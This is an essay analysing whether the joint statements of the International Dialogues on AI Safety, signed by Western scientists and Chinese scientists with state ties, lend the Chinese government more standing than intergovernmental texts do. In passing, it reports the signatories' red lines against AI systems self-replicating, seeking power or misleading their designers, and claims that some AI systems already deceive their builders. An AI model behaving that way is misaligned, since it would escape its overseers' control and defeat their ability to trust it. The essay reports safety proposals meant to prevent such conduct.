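# Joint AI safety statements by Western scientists and Chinese scientists with state ties

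## The dialogues, their statements and the meaning of legitimization cost

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings at which scientists from China, North America and Europe discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence, such as AI systems that escape human control or help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. Each meeting ends with a public statement that participants sign by name. There have been five meetings, the first at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023 and the latest in London in April 2026.

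Many of the Chinese signatories work for universities, laboratories or research institutes that the Chinese state owns or funds. China is a one-party state, and its critics have reason to ask what its government gains when famous foreign scientists sign statements alongside its employees. But Western governments also officially agree to texts on AI with China. The question is therefore whether the scientists' signatures give the Chinese government more or less standing than texts that governments sign. Answering it requires facts about the meetings and a clear definition of "standing".

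### Founders, organizers and funders

Four scientists convened the first meeting, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Two hold posts at Tsinghua University, a Chinese state university in Beijing. Andrew Yao is a dean there, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research. The other two are Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Yao's institute at Tsinghua, IIIS, still named the same four as founders in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

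Western groups have always organized the dialogues. FAR.AI, an American AI safety research non-profit, ran the first meeting, according to its report *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The Forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and then became a separate American charity. FAR.AI dates the separation to the second half of 2024 in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, but announced its completion only in May 2025, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The two remain close, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, sits on the Forum's board in a personal capacity. The Forum's stated aim, in *Our mission*, is global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks and shares the benefits of AI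 widely.

The disclosed funding is private. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended two grants to the Forum totaling $1,167,513. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists two 2024 grants by Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype: $580,000 for the Forum and $500,000 for IDAIS. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. These grants total about $2.7 million. Chinese institutions have contributed as partners for the two meetings in China, and at least one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), is a research institute that began with government backing. The Chinese role in IDAIS therefore goes beyond a few scientists attending as guests of Western colleagues, but IDAIS is not a Chinese government project.

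### The five meetings

- October 2023, Ditchley Park, near Oxford. FAR.AI organized the meeting with the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation, which owns the house. The signatories called for coordinated global action on AI safety, including mandatory registration of highly capable models. (Some later lists give 31 October as the date of the meeting, but that is the day on which the organizers released the statement.)
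- 10–11 March 2024, the Aman Summer Palace, Beijing. The Safe AI Forum hosted with BAAI, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The signatories proposed "red lines", things that AI systems must never do and that developers must never build them to do, such as replicating themselves autonomously or deceiving their creators.
- 6–8 September 2024, the Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice. The Forum hosted with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank; FAR.AI gives these dates in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), though another of its pages has the meeting start on the 5th. The signatories took up the enforcement of the Beijing red lines, and proposed that national authorities prepare together for AI emergencies.
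- 22–25 July 2025, Shanghai. The Forum's partners, according to IDAIS, were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is also dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The signatories addressed evidence that some AI systems already deceive the people who build them, and what developers and governments should do about it.
- 17–19 April 2026, the Royal Society, London, with the statement published in May. The Forum hosted with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The signatories asked states to treat the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. The full text, in Chinese and English, is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item of 27 May from the institute that Zhang founded.

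### How a meeting produces a signed text

The participants first present research and argue about policy in private, then turn the discussion into a draft. They agreed on a text by the end of the first day in Beijing, while in London they drafted and signed the statement over three days. Governance scholars such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield, then of the University of Toronto, took part in Beijing alongside the computer scientists.

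Participants sign as individuals, so a co-signature commits the signatory but does not formally commit an employer or a government. In practice this distinction is less clear, because the organizers print a position beside almost every name. The Ditchley statement, which has 19 signatories, lists HongJiang Zhang as chairman of BAAI, with no note that the signatories sign in a personal capacity. Organizers also sign, including Gleave and Heide on the Ditchley statement.

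Once the text is ready, the scientists present it to people with power. On the second day in Beijing, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. In Venice they presented their proposals to policy experts and former heads of state, and in Shanghai again to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. FAR.AI's account of the Beijing meeting says the officials expressed "enthusiasm". This is weak evidence, since the account comes from the hosts and doesn't name the officials, and an official risks very little by speaking warmly at a private meeting. The order of events is more informative. According to the organizers, the officials in Beijing and Shanghai received a finished text and did not negotiate its wording, unlike diplomats who negotiate a declaration line by line.

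However, the division between those who write the statements and those who listen is not strict. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the Venice meeting with the policymakers on its second day, and IDAIS lists her as a signatory.

Diplomats call meetings of this type Track II dialogues, in which people who do not formally represent their governments discuss matters of state. Official negotiations between governments are called Track I. Track II participants can try out ideas that no government has approved, and any government can disown the result. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organizers by the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), deals mainly with dialogues between people from US and Chinese institutions who hold no official mandate and mostly have a technical background in AI. IDAIS fits that description fairly well. Its supporters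 also compare it to the Pugwash conferences, at which Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes this comparison in Noema, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting.

The dialogues were informal, but their organizers wanted them to reach governments from the start. They said one purpose of the first meeting was to "inform intergovernmental processes", and they released the Ditchley statement just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

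### What legitimization cost is

Legitimization cost is the standing that an authoritarian government gains, at home or abroad, from a joint text. It is a cost only to those who do not want the government to gain that standing. A Chinese official would consider the same gain a benefit. A Western scientist might not care about it, or might regret it and still accept it in exchange for fewer AI accidents. Showing that a text has a legitimization cost therefore does not show that nobody should have signed it.

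The Chinese government's gain in legitimacy from a joint statement is how much better some group of people thinks of the government because of that statement. The government would have plenty of standing even if no foreign scientist had ever signed anything with a Chinese colleague, since China has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and some of the world's leading AI companies. The gain is hard to observe. It is much easier to find a government publicizing a statement, but publicity is evidence that officials hoped for a gain, not that they got one.

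People who worry about such gains sometimes worry about different things. Readers can take at least four different messages from a joint statement.

One is recognition of the government as a peer that others must deal with on equal terms. The London signatories, for example, said leading AI jurisdictions had "a particular responsibility for coordination" and singled out the United States and China. This fairly describes who builds advanced AI, but it also places the two governments side by side, as the Chinese government would like.

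Endorsement of a government's policies goes further, because it concerns what the government does and not just how much it matters. Neither the Ditchley statement nor the London one names or praises a Chinese law, but a statement can still endorse policies indirectly. The Ditchley signatories recommended that governments monitor large data centres and require developers to register powerful models. Any government that already does something similar can, without quite lying, present the recommendation as approval from the world's leading experts.

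A host government can also gain prestige from association with respected people, which requires no joint text. On 24 July 2025, while the Shanghai dialogue was in session, the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, met a group of experts that included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had received the Nobel Prize in Physics the year before. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) includes a photograph of the two men, with both prizes mentioned in the caption. Hinton signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, but he was also there to speak at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a large annual event that the city hosts, and the city's account presents the meeting as one with experts attending that conference. The photograph might well exist even if the dialogue had never taken place. Since much of the prestige comes from the visit itself, a fair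 estimate of the legitimization cost of signing has to exclude that part.

The last message comes from the omission of abuses. The Ditchley and London statements cover terrorists, criminals, reckless developers and AI systems that escape control, but not governments that use AI to watch or censor their own citizens. This omission does not firmly show that the foreign signatories agreed to leave the subject out, though a reader who cares about it may conclude that they did. A text about cyberattacks on hospitals has no obvious place for a paragraph on surveillance, and both statements also omit the conduct of Western governments. An omission means more when the audience expected the signatory to address the subject.

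An act can send some of these messages and not others. Two governments might sign a text that includes a clause on human rights, which would grant recognition but break the silence on that subject. A scientist might pose for a photograph with an official but refuse to sign anything. Someone who objects to "legitimizing Beijing" should be able to say which message they mean, since a remedy for one may not address another.

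### Audiences at home and abroad

The definition mentions two places where a government can gain standing, at home and abroad. Inside China, the audience consists of the public, officials outside the small circle that deals with AI, and scientists who watch which subjects are safe to work on. The government gains standing with them if they conclude that the world's best scientists come to Beijing and Shanghai to seek its cooperation. The foreign audience is more mixed. It consists of Western voters and politicians, and of governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America that are deciding whose rules for AI to follow. Among them, the government would gain a reputation as a responsible power.

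A statement could get warm coverage in Chinese media and remain almost unknown in the West, or the reverse. The organizers also issue the statements in both English and Chinese, and the two versions can differ. In English, a footnote in the London statement defines "non-state actors" as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese version instead defines them by their lack of government authorization, though the practical difference may be small.

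The officials who hear the scientists present a statement in person are also an audience. With them, the foreign signatures may do more to press the government to act than to flatter it. The same signatures raise both the Chinese scientists' standing in Beijing and the government's own standing, but these are separate effects.

### The texts for comparison and four questions to ask

An intergovernmental text is a declaration, resolution or joint statement that governments adopt. The closest to the IDAIS statements in subject and date are the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI of 2024 (one proposed by the United States, the other by China) and the statement of the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. Two documents from the World AI Conference belong with them, with the caution that Chinese hosts held the conference in China: the *Shanghai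 Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, and the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Jiemian.

Four questions make it possible to compare such different documents, and one can put them to any joint text:

- Who is seen to endorse it?
- What are they seen to endorse?
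- Before which audience?
- Can they take it back?

The wording "seen to" is deliberate, because standing depends on what an audience believes and only indirectly on what a document contains. For example, the names used for a text can affect what readers believe about it. The organizers call their texts consensus statements, but others use different names. *Special Edition*, the aisafetychina newsletter's recap of the 2025 conference, calls the Shanghai text the "Shanghai Consensus", and Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* uses much the same name for what Hinton and more than 20 others signed. Tsinghua IIIS calls the London text a "Declaration". A casual reader could easily mistake the Shanghai Consensus of 2025, which individuals signed, for a sequel to the Shanghai Declaration of 2024, which came out of an official conference. That reader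 would then give the scientists' text something close to a government's authority, whether or not this was intended.

People judge what the signatories endorse by how much of the text reaches them. The London statement contains several pages of technical recommendations, most of which place demands on governments and companies, and few people will read them. If most people see only a headline with Bengio's name in it, the main gain is the association with him, and the careful drafting matters little except to specialists. The same is true of texts between governments, perhaps more so, because leaders' photographs tend to reach more people than communiqués.

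The chance to withdraw matters because signatories may come to regret how others use their names. A Western scientist can publish a retraction the same day without anyone's permission. A government can also reverse itself, but it has to get its own ministries to agree and will offend the other parties, so it is more likely to decline to sign the next statement than to repudiate the last one. Scientists can also decline, and the series of dialogues regularly gives them the chance. Hinton signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and could have declined each time. Whether a Chinese scientist at a state university has the same freedom to refuse or withdraw a signature depends on how tightly the state controls the people who sign.

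## The case that scientists' signatures cost less than governments'

No government signs the IDAIS statements, which is the main reason to think they give Beijing less standing than official texts do. An argument built on this fact has four premises. First, without state signatures, no state recognizes another as a peer. Second, the signatories speak for themselves, so Beijing cannot say that another government agreed with it. Third, scientists can keep a text narrow and leave out diplomatic formulas. Fourth, an individual can later criticize, decline to sign again or withdraw.

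None of the best-known signatories seems to have made this whole argument, and parts of it are a reconstruction. The closest published version is *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), from the British think tank Chatham House. It argues that state-led efforts cannot escape politicization, while exchanges between scientists can take some of the politics out of AI safety, partly because scientists find it easier than political leaders to admit uncertainty.

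That is a claim about politics in general, not about what the Chinese government gains. Some of its examples also involve governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is made up of governments, and the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio led came out alongside an official summit in Seoul. Chatham House also concedes that policymakers can co-opt or reframe what independent experts tell them, which is roughly what critics of the dialogues fear.

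### Why participants say they sign

Bengio has explained his reasons most often. In September 2024 he told Meaghan Tobin of the New York Times that talks between American and Soviet scientists had helped avert nuclear catastrophe, and he saw the dialogues the same way. After the Beijing meeting he said the leading AI countries needed to collaborate to understand and reduce the risks. He also wanted work to start at once on "both scientific and political solutions", according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024).

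Hadfield went to Venice for a more practical reason. No plan existed for what to do if AI models began to improve themselves without human help, and she wanted to discuss one. She asked Tobin to imagine that some models began to do this within six months, then asked, "who are you going to call?" Other scientists at the meeting said the conversations mattered because scientific exchange between the two countries was shrinking.

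Russell told reporters in Hong Kong that he and his colleagues ran the dialogues "specifically to encourage cooperation on safety", and he credited them with producing the red lines (Gu, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, 2025). A few days after the Shanghai dialogue, he spoke of reducing the "arms race mentality" in AI (Jin, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*, 2025). Hinton's reasons are harder to establish because the organizers' announcements of the Beijing and Venice statements name him among the participants but quote other people.

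The organizers say the purpose is to build a shared understanding of the risks and a foundation for further cooperation. They also note that the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, which addresses concerns about corporate influence but not about government influence.

These are all reasons to think that talking is urgent, but they don't show that signing carries little political risk. Someone who expects a catastrophe might sign even if the political risk were high, so the participants' sincerity doesn't settle how large the risk is.

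### Gardels and the appeal to scientists as human beings

Nathan Gardels comes closer to explaining why a scientist's signature might differ in kind from a government's. His Noema essay on the Venice meeting begins with the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists from East and West to meet "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed", but as human beings. That appeal led to the Pugwash conferences, to which he compares IDAIS. He argues that large companies and national security concerns now drive AI development, and that only the "ethical weight" of disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside has a chance of correcting this.

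Gardels does not discuss what the Chinese government might gain, but his argument implies that a person who signs as a human being cannot give it recognition on behalf of a nation.

Gardels is not a neutral observer, because he edits Noema and co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting and whose president, Dawn Nakagawa, signed the statement. He also oversells the result by calling it the first consensus between scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good, although the Ditchley signatories had already called AI safety "a global public good" in 2023. "Disinterested" does not fit everyone who signed. IDAIS's list of Venice signatories includes Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI, and Sam Bowman, who works for the American AI company Anthropic. Both may be sincere, but their employers compete in the race that Gardels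 wants scientists to restrain.

### No state signs, so no state recognizes another

Neither Gardels nor the scientists put the first premise this way, but it is hard to fault formally. When 28 countries, including China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, each accepted the others as parties to a common text. No government is a party to an IDAIS statement. A few signatories hold public office outside China, such as Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, who signed in Venice, but she signed as an individual, like everyone else.

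An opponent can reply that recognition does not require a signature. Chinese officials met the scientists in Beijing, and the Financial Times's *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* described their presence as a signal of "tacit official endorsement" for the forum and its outcomes. If the Chinese government visibly supports the meeting, the foreigners who attend are dealing with that government, regardless of who signs. The London statement's sentence about the United States and China also puts the two governments on an equal footing, though neither signed it.

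However, the Financial Times describes the Chinese government endorsing the scientists. That endorsement raises the standing of the forum, and perhaps of its Chinese participants, but it does not show that any foreign government has accepted China as a peer. Governments had already done so. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI safety, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. By the time of the London meeting, a sentence from scientists about the importance of both countries could add very little.

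But if China's position as a peer was already secure, as this reply holds, then another intergovernmental declaration would add little recognition either. The first premise still favors the scientists' texts, but by less than it seems to.

### Beijing cannot say that another government agreed

The second premise fits Gardels's appeal to scientists as human beings, and events in 2026 illustrate it. After Trump visited China that May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that both presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ranked the planned talks among the visit's three main achievements, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Beijing could announce an American president's agreement, which an American minister then publicly backed, but it could not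 make a comparable announcement about anything Bengio or Russell signed in London a month earlier.

But readers may not distinguish a famous scientist from his country, and there is some evidence that even specialists fail to, at least on the Chinese side.

MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, presents statements by the Chinese government and by "prominent figures" together as signals from China in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo includes a warning from Xi Jinping about loss of control alongside the concerns of Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, who have all signed IDAIS statements. This grouping is partly excusable because the three signatories help to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

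Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, also cites Beijing's policy documents and the activity of Chinese scientists one after the other as evidence that China is open to dialogue. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, speaks publicly about China's position as well as her own opinions. In Paris in February 2025, she said that "China is willing" to work with other countries on AI safety, according to the website China-US Focus. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* described her as both "a representative of China" and a former official who is now an academic.

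Even people who favor the dialogues blur the distinction between scientists and their governments. Chatham House calls the March 2024 meeting a "Beijing-hosted high-level dialogue", which many readers would take to mean that the Chinese government hosted it. Gardels places the first IDAIS meeting at Bletchley Park, where the governments met, but it took place at Ditchley Park. This small mistake makes a private meeting sound official. He also justifies printing the Venice proposals at length by the fact that scientists from both East and West agreed on them. The agreement is news because of the scientists' nationalities, even though the manifesto expressed the hope that scientists would leave nationality behind.

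These examples come from think tanks, journalists and an essayist, so they show that the mistake is easy to make but not how common it is among ordinary readers. They also suggest that readers make it mostly about Chinese scientists. Readers treat Yao or Fu as speaking for China, but few would take Bengio's signature as Canada's or Russell's as the United States'.

That asymmetry is the best reply to the objection. Beijing could claim another government's agreement only if readers confused the *foreign* scientists with their governments, and there is much less sign of that. So the second premise still holds as worded. But it leaves out that the Chinese government can get credit abroad for its scientists' concern about AI without promising anything itself. With an official text, the government at least puts its own name to the commitment.

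### Scientists can keep a text narrow

Chatham House notes that governments define AI safety according to their political priorities, which is a reason to value narrow texts. China's definition explicitly includes sovereignty, social stability and national security, while Western governments speak of rights and democratic values. Diplomats who want a common declaration have to find words that cover both. At Bletchley, for example, governments agreed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" (quoted by MIRI), which each can interpret as it likes.

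The Beijing signatories avoided the problem by listing things that AI systems should not do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines:

- copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance
- taking actions that unduly increase their own power and influence
- substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
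- carrying out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently misleading designers or regulators about whether they might cross any of the other lines

A person can accept this list without having a view of the Chinese political system. The text does not name any current government and contains nothing about sovereignty or social stability.

However, scientists do not always keep their statements narrow, even though they are free to. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice signatories called the efforts that came out of two intergovernmental summits "laudable". They asked for an international body to ensure that states adopt safety measures, with penalties such as loss of market access. They also called on states to keep AI safety separate from "broader geostrategic competition". That may be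 good advice, but it takes a side in the argument over how the United States should deal with China. An American who wants to keep every form of pressure available would say that the signatories had endorsed a position Beijing would welcome.

This breadth is to be expected. Bengio told the Financial Times that governments around the world should impose the red lines, and asking governments to impose rules necessarily involves politics.

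A defender can answer that an ambitious text need not be flattering. The Beijing signatories proposed that access to global markets should depend on whether a country's regulations pass an international audit. A government that guards its sovereignty has little reason to welcome that, and China would have to submit to the audit too. Scientists can also drop a clause without consulting a foreign ministry, so they do have more control over their words than diplomats. But the premise is only about what scientists can do, so each text has to be checked separately for what they did.

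Scientists also have less control than governments over what signatories say alongside the text. When Russell spoke in Hong Kong about the red lines, he added that China had at least as much interest in safety cooperation as the United States, and that several senior Chinese politicians understood the risks of uncontrolled AI. He may well be right. But Gu was writing for China Daily, a state newspaper, so its readers saw a signatory praise China in a way the signed statement does not. This problem comes from giving interviews rather than from signing, since Russell could have said the same without any statement, though the dialogues do give reporters a reason to ask.

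### An individual can criticize, decline or withdraw

The Paris panel of February 2025 is a small test of the fourth premise. Bengio and Fu Ying had already signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Fu thanked Bengio for the international safety report and said she had not finished its Chinese translation, which was more than 400 pages long. She argued that open-source models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, could be easier to regulate. Bengio disagreed and said such models could be easier to exploit, though he accepted that people can spot problems in them more easily. Both signed another statement in Shanghai five months later.

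So a signatory can contradict a prominent Chinese co-signatory in public and return to the next meeting. But that disagreement was about open-source software, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if Bengio criticized Chinese censorship from the same stage. A scientist who values the meetings has an obvious reason to avoid such criticism.

Declining to sign again is easier, but hardly anyone notices it. Of the 19 people who signed at Ditchley Park, ten are missing from the Shanghai list that IDAIS published, and six of those, including Ed Felten of Princeton and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, signed none of the next three statements. IDAIS gives no reasons, and the missing signatories may have objected to something, had other plans, or not been invited. Because readers can't tell which, the absences don't reduce the legitimacy that the earlier signatures gave Beijing. A scientist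 who wants to reduce it has to say why they are leaving, and even then the old statement stays online with their name on it.

Chinese scientists with state employers may not have the same freedom to withdraw their names. That matters less here because the gain in standing comes mainly from the foreign signatories, who have the most freedom to withdraw.

This freedom depends on scientists signing as individuals, though, and excluding governments is not enough to secure it. After a private biosecurity dialogue in Beijing in November 2025, the American non-profit NTI and a Chinese arms control association, CACDA, issued a joint statement as organizations. A participating expert who later regretted the text could criticize it but would have no personal signature to withdraw.

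## The case that scientists' signatures cost more

Nobody seems to have argued in print that the IDAIS statements give Beijing more standing than a government's signature would, or to have attacked the dialogues by name. The parts of that argument appear separately in criticism of unofficial exchange with China, research on how dictatorships manage their reputations, and the reaction to a panel in Washington in April 2026 that included two IDAIS signatories.

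The argument starts from the fact that no government signs, just as the opposite argument does, but it treats this as the problem. A critic could make four claims:

- People believe independent experts more readily than they believe governments.
- Chinese signatories are less free than Western ones.
- Scientists lack the lawyers, officials and parliaments that make governments careful.
- The word "scientists" hides the part that the state plays on one side.

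### People believe experts more readily than governments

Most people assume that the American government wanted something in return, perhaps on trade, when it agrees to a text with China. They are more likely to think that Hinton signed one because he believes it. A government that wants to look responsible should therefore gain more from Hinton's name than from a minister's.

Research on dictatorships lends this some support. In *Making the World Safe for Dictatorship* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Dukalskis uses the term "authoritarian image management" for what a state "or its proxies" do to make its political system look legitimate to foreigners. He explains in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that such governments do this because they think a good image abroad helps them keep power at home. In The Loop's *How dictatorships manage their image*, he gives the example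 of apartheid South Africa, which paid for opinion-shapers to tour the country. A government would have little reason to pay for outsiders' approval if its own statements were just as convincing. But the methods he lists are mostly propaganda, advertising, censorship and the silencing of exiles, and IDAIS, which has private Western funders, is very different from a sponsored tour.

An anecdote also suggests what foreign prestige can be worth inside China. For the Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks*, a chapter of a 2018 report on Chinese influence in the United States, researchers interviewed 17 China specialists at 11 American think tanks. One had heard from a Chinese think-tank director that a university's party secretary had paid the director a bonus of several hundred thousand dollars for bringing a prestigious group of Western China watchers to the country. The story is second-hand, and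 it shows that a university valued the visitors, not that anyone thought better of the government because of them.

The best objection is that experts lend their credibility to what they say, and the IDAIS signatories say that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Chinese government does not always welcome that warning. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Chinese media called such warnings "fear marketing" by American firms that wanted to keep their lead (NDTV, *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*). If the government considers the warnings a trick, it gains less when famous scientists repeat them.

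But officials and editors can use the names and skip the parts they dislike. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* draws on more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources about four Western essays on AI safety. It found that the summaries were credible and urgent but often left out competition with the United States and the Communist Party's control over AI. Chinese editors would have less to cut from an IDAIS statement, because the scientists have already left the Party out.

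So a scientist's name is probably worth more than a minister's to each person who notices it. Experiments on endorsement could measure how much more, but the name's total value also depends on how many people notice it.

### Chinese signatories are less free than Western ones

A Canadian scientist can sign a statement in Beijing and attack Canada's AI policy the following week, but a professor at a Chinese state university who attacked the Party's AI policy would risk his job. If both keep signing and giving interviews, the public hears a lot about Western governments' failures and very little about the Chinese government's. Governments don't create this imbalance when they sign a text together, because each side's diplomats defend their own government.

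The think-tank specialists in the Hoover chapter said their Chinese counterparts kept to official talking points because they feared trouble at home if they said anything unusual in front of their peers. They also said new rules generally limited Chinese scholars to one foreign trip a year. A Chinese scholar told one of the Americans that someone writes a report after every meeting with an American expert. Chinese institutions also needed the central government's approval to host a dialogue, including approval of the topics and the foreign guests. If that rule still applied in 2024 and 2025, officials could have vetted the IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, though not those in Venice and London.

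These specialists spoke anonymously in 2018 about foreign policy dialogues, and Chinese participants might describe the meetings differently. Most of the specialists' complaints were that the meetings had become useless. That is a reason not to attend, but a dull meeting where everyone recites slogans doesn't obviously give Beijing any standing.

A more recent example is the public discussion of AI's existential risks that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. His guests were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and, joining from China, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders opened with a list of dangers that included AI reading every American's emails and texts. Later he asked Xue what China was doing to regulate AI. Xue described a flexible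 system in which government and companies work together. He conceded that it had "weaknesses and problems here and there" but did not mention censorship or surveillance.

Censorship would have been relevant to the question. China's internet regulator issued standards in March 2025 that require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The standards name 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" top the list. A body involved in the drafting helped write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Alex Colville, who wrote the article, asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs, and two named none. Xue may have left all this out because he had only a few minutes, but an American professor with the same amount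 of time could have criticized Washington without worrying about his job.

Chinese scientists sometimes take positions that their government doesn't share. MIRI notes that Zeng signed the call for a pause on giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. At the panel, he said that he, Xue and Tegmark had backed a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Five months later, China's foreign ministry was dismissing much milder proposals.

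This shows that they can disagree about technology, but not that they can criticize the Party. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* sensibly cautions that experts who know the system generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that a prominent person may sometimes be acting as a mouthpiece. Specialists know to discount such statements for this reason, but most people who see a list of names don't.

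The critic's case is weaker on the Chinese side. Chinese diplomats are even less free to speak than Chinese professors, so replacing the scientists with governments would not make that side franker. The comparison depends on whether the dialogues change how Western scientists behave, for example by rewarding the polite ones with invitations.

The Hoover chapter contains an accusation of that kind against Fu Ying, who has signed three IDAIS statements. Several specialists said she worked mainly with American scholars who were friendlier to the Chinese government's view and kept out those with challenging views. One added that she and a former chief executive of Hong Kong gained "a certain added legitimacy at home" by speaking at prestigious American venues. That legitimacy went to the two speakers, and the government would benefit only indirectly. Fu also has less control over IDAIS, since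 a Western organization runs it. The think tanks usually refused when Chinese officials asked them to exclude someone, and most of the events went ahead anyway.

### Scientists lack a government's lawyers, officials and parliament

Before a democratic government signs a joint text with China, its lawyers can check what China might later claim the text means. Human rights officials can ask for a clause, and members of parliament can question the minister. The government can also refuse to sign until it gets something in return. Yoshua Bengio can withhold only his signature, because he has no control over tariffs.

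NCAFP (2023), a New York organization that runs dialogues with China, describes an unofficial meeting where participants argued about what Presidents Biden and Xi had settled in Bali in 2022. American participants agreed that it would help to reaffirm the "understanding" from Bali, but pointed out that the US readout, their government's account of the Bali meeting, mentioned no agreements, only assurances and a commitment to work on principles. They could contest the Chinese interpretation because their government had published its own version. IDAIS signatories share one statement, so a scientist who reads a sentence differently from a Chinese colleague has no official record to cite.

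Michael Rosen (2026) makes a related complaint in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, that advocates for democracy and privacy rights were "nowhere to be found" on the Sanders panel. The criticism applies less to the IDAIS meeting in Venice, where Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed the statement. But she was one signatory among many and had no power to block the text.

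All this assumes that governments use their advantages when they sign texts on AI, and their record is mixed. China accepted the Bletchley Declaration, which says that the protection of human rights needs attention. That is a real result, although the phrase is general enough for China to accept without changing anything. The declaration is not a treaty, so parliaments did not have to approve it.

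The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, the clearest example of governments using their power to say no. But Britain's stated reasons were a lack of practical clarity and unanswered questions about national security, not how China treats its citizens.

The Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 is a worse example for the critic. Lee writes that the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but that neither government agreed to slow anything down. She describes no human rights condition on the dialogue or the channel. Before the talks, Trump volunteered that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. That public claim of agreement from a US president was more useful to the Chinese government than anything it has gained from an IDAIS statement.

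Participants in unofficial talks can also get help from officials. Shortly before Biden met Xi in November 2023, Pentagon and White House officials asked Americans in one such dialogue to sound out the Chinese side, according to The Wire China (2024). Scientists could ask officials for advice too, but they would then look less independent, and their names are valuable because they are independent.

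Organizers might add that bargaining is the wrong model. IAPS warns in its guide that talks between governments may involve more negotiation than is ideal for a safety dialogue. Avoiding bargaining is reasonable if the aim is to understand a technical risk. But once the scientists publish a signed text, Beijing can use it, and they have received no political concession in return.

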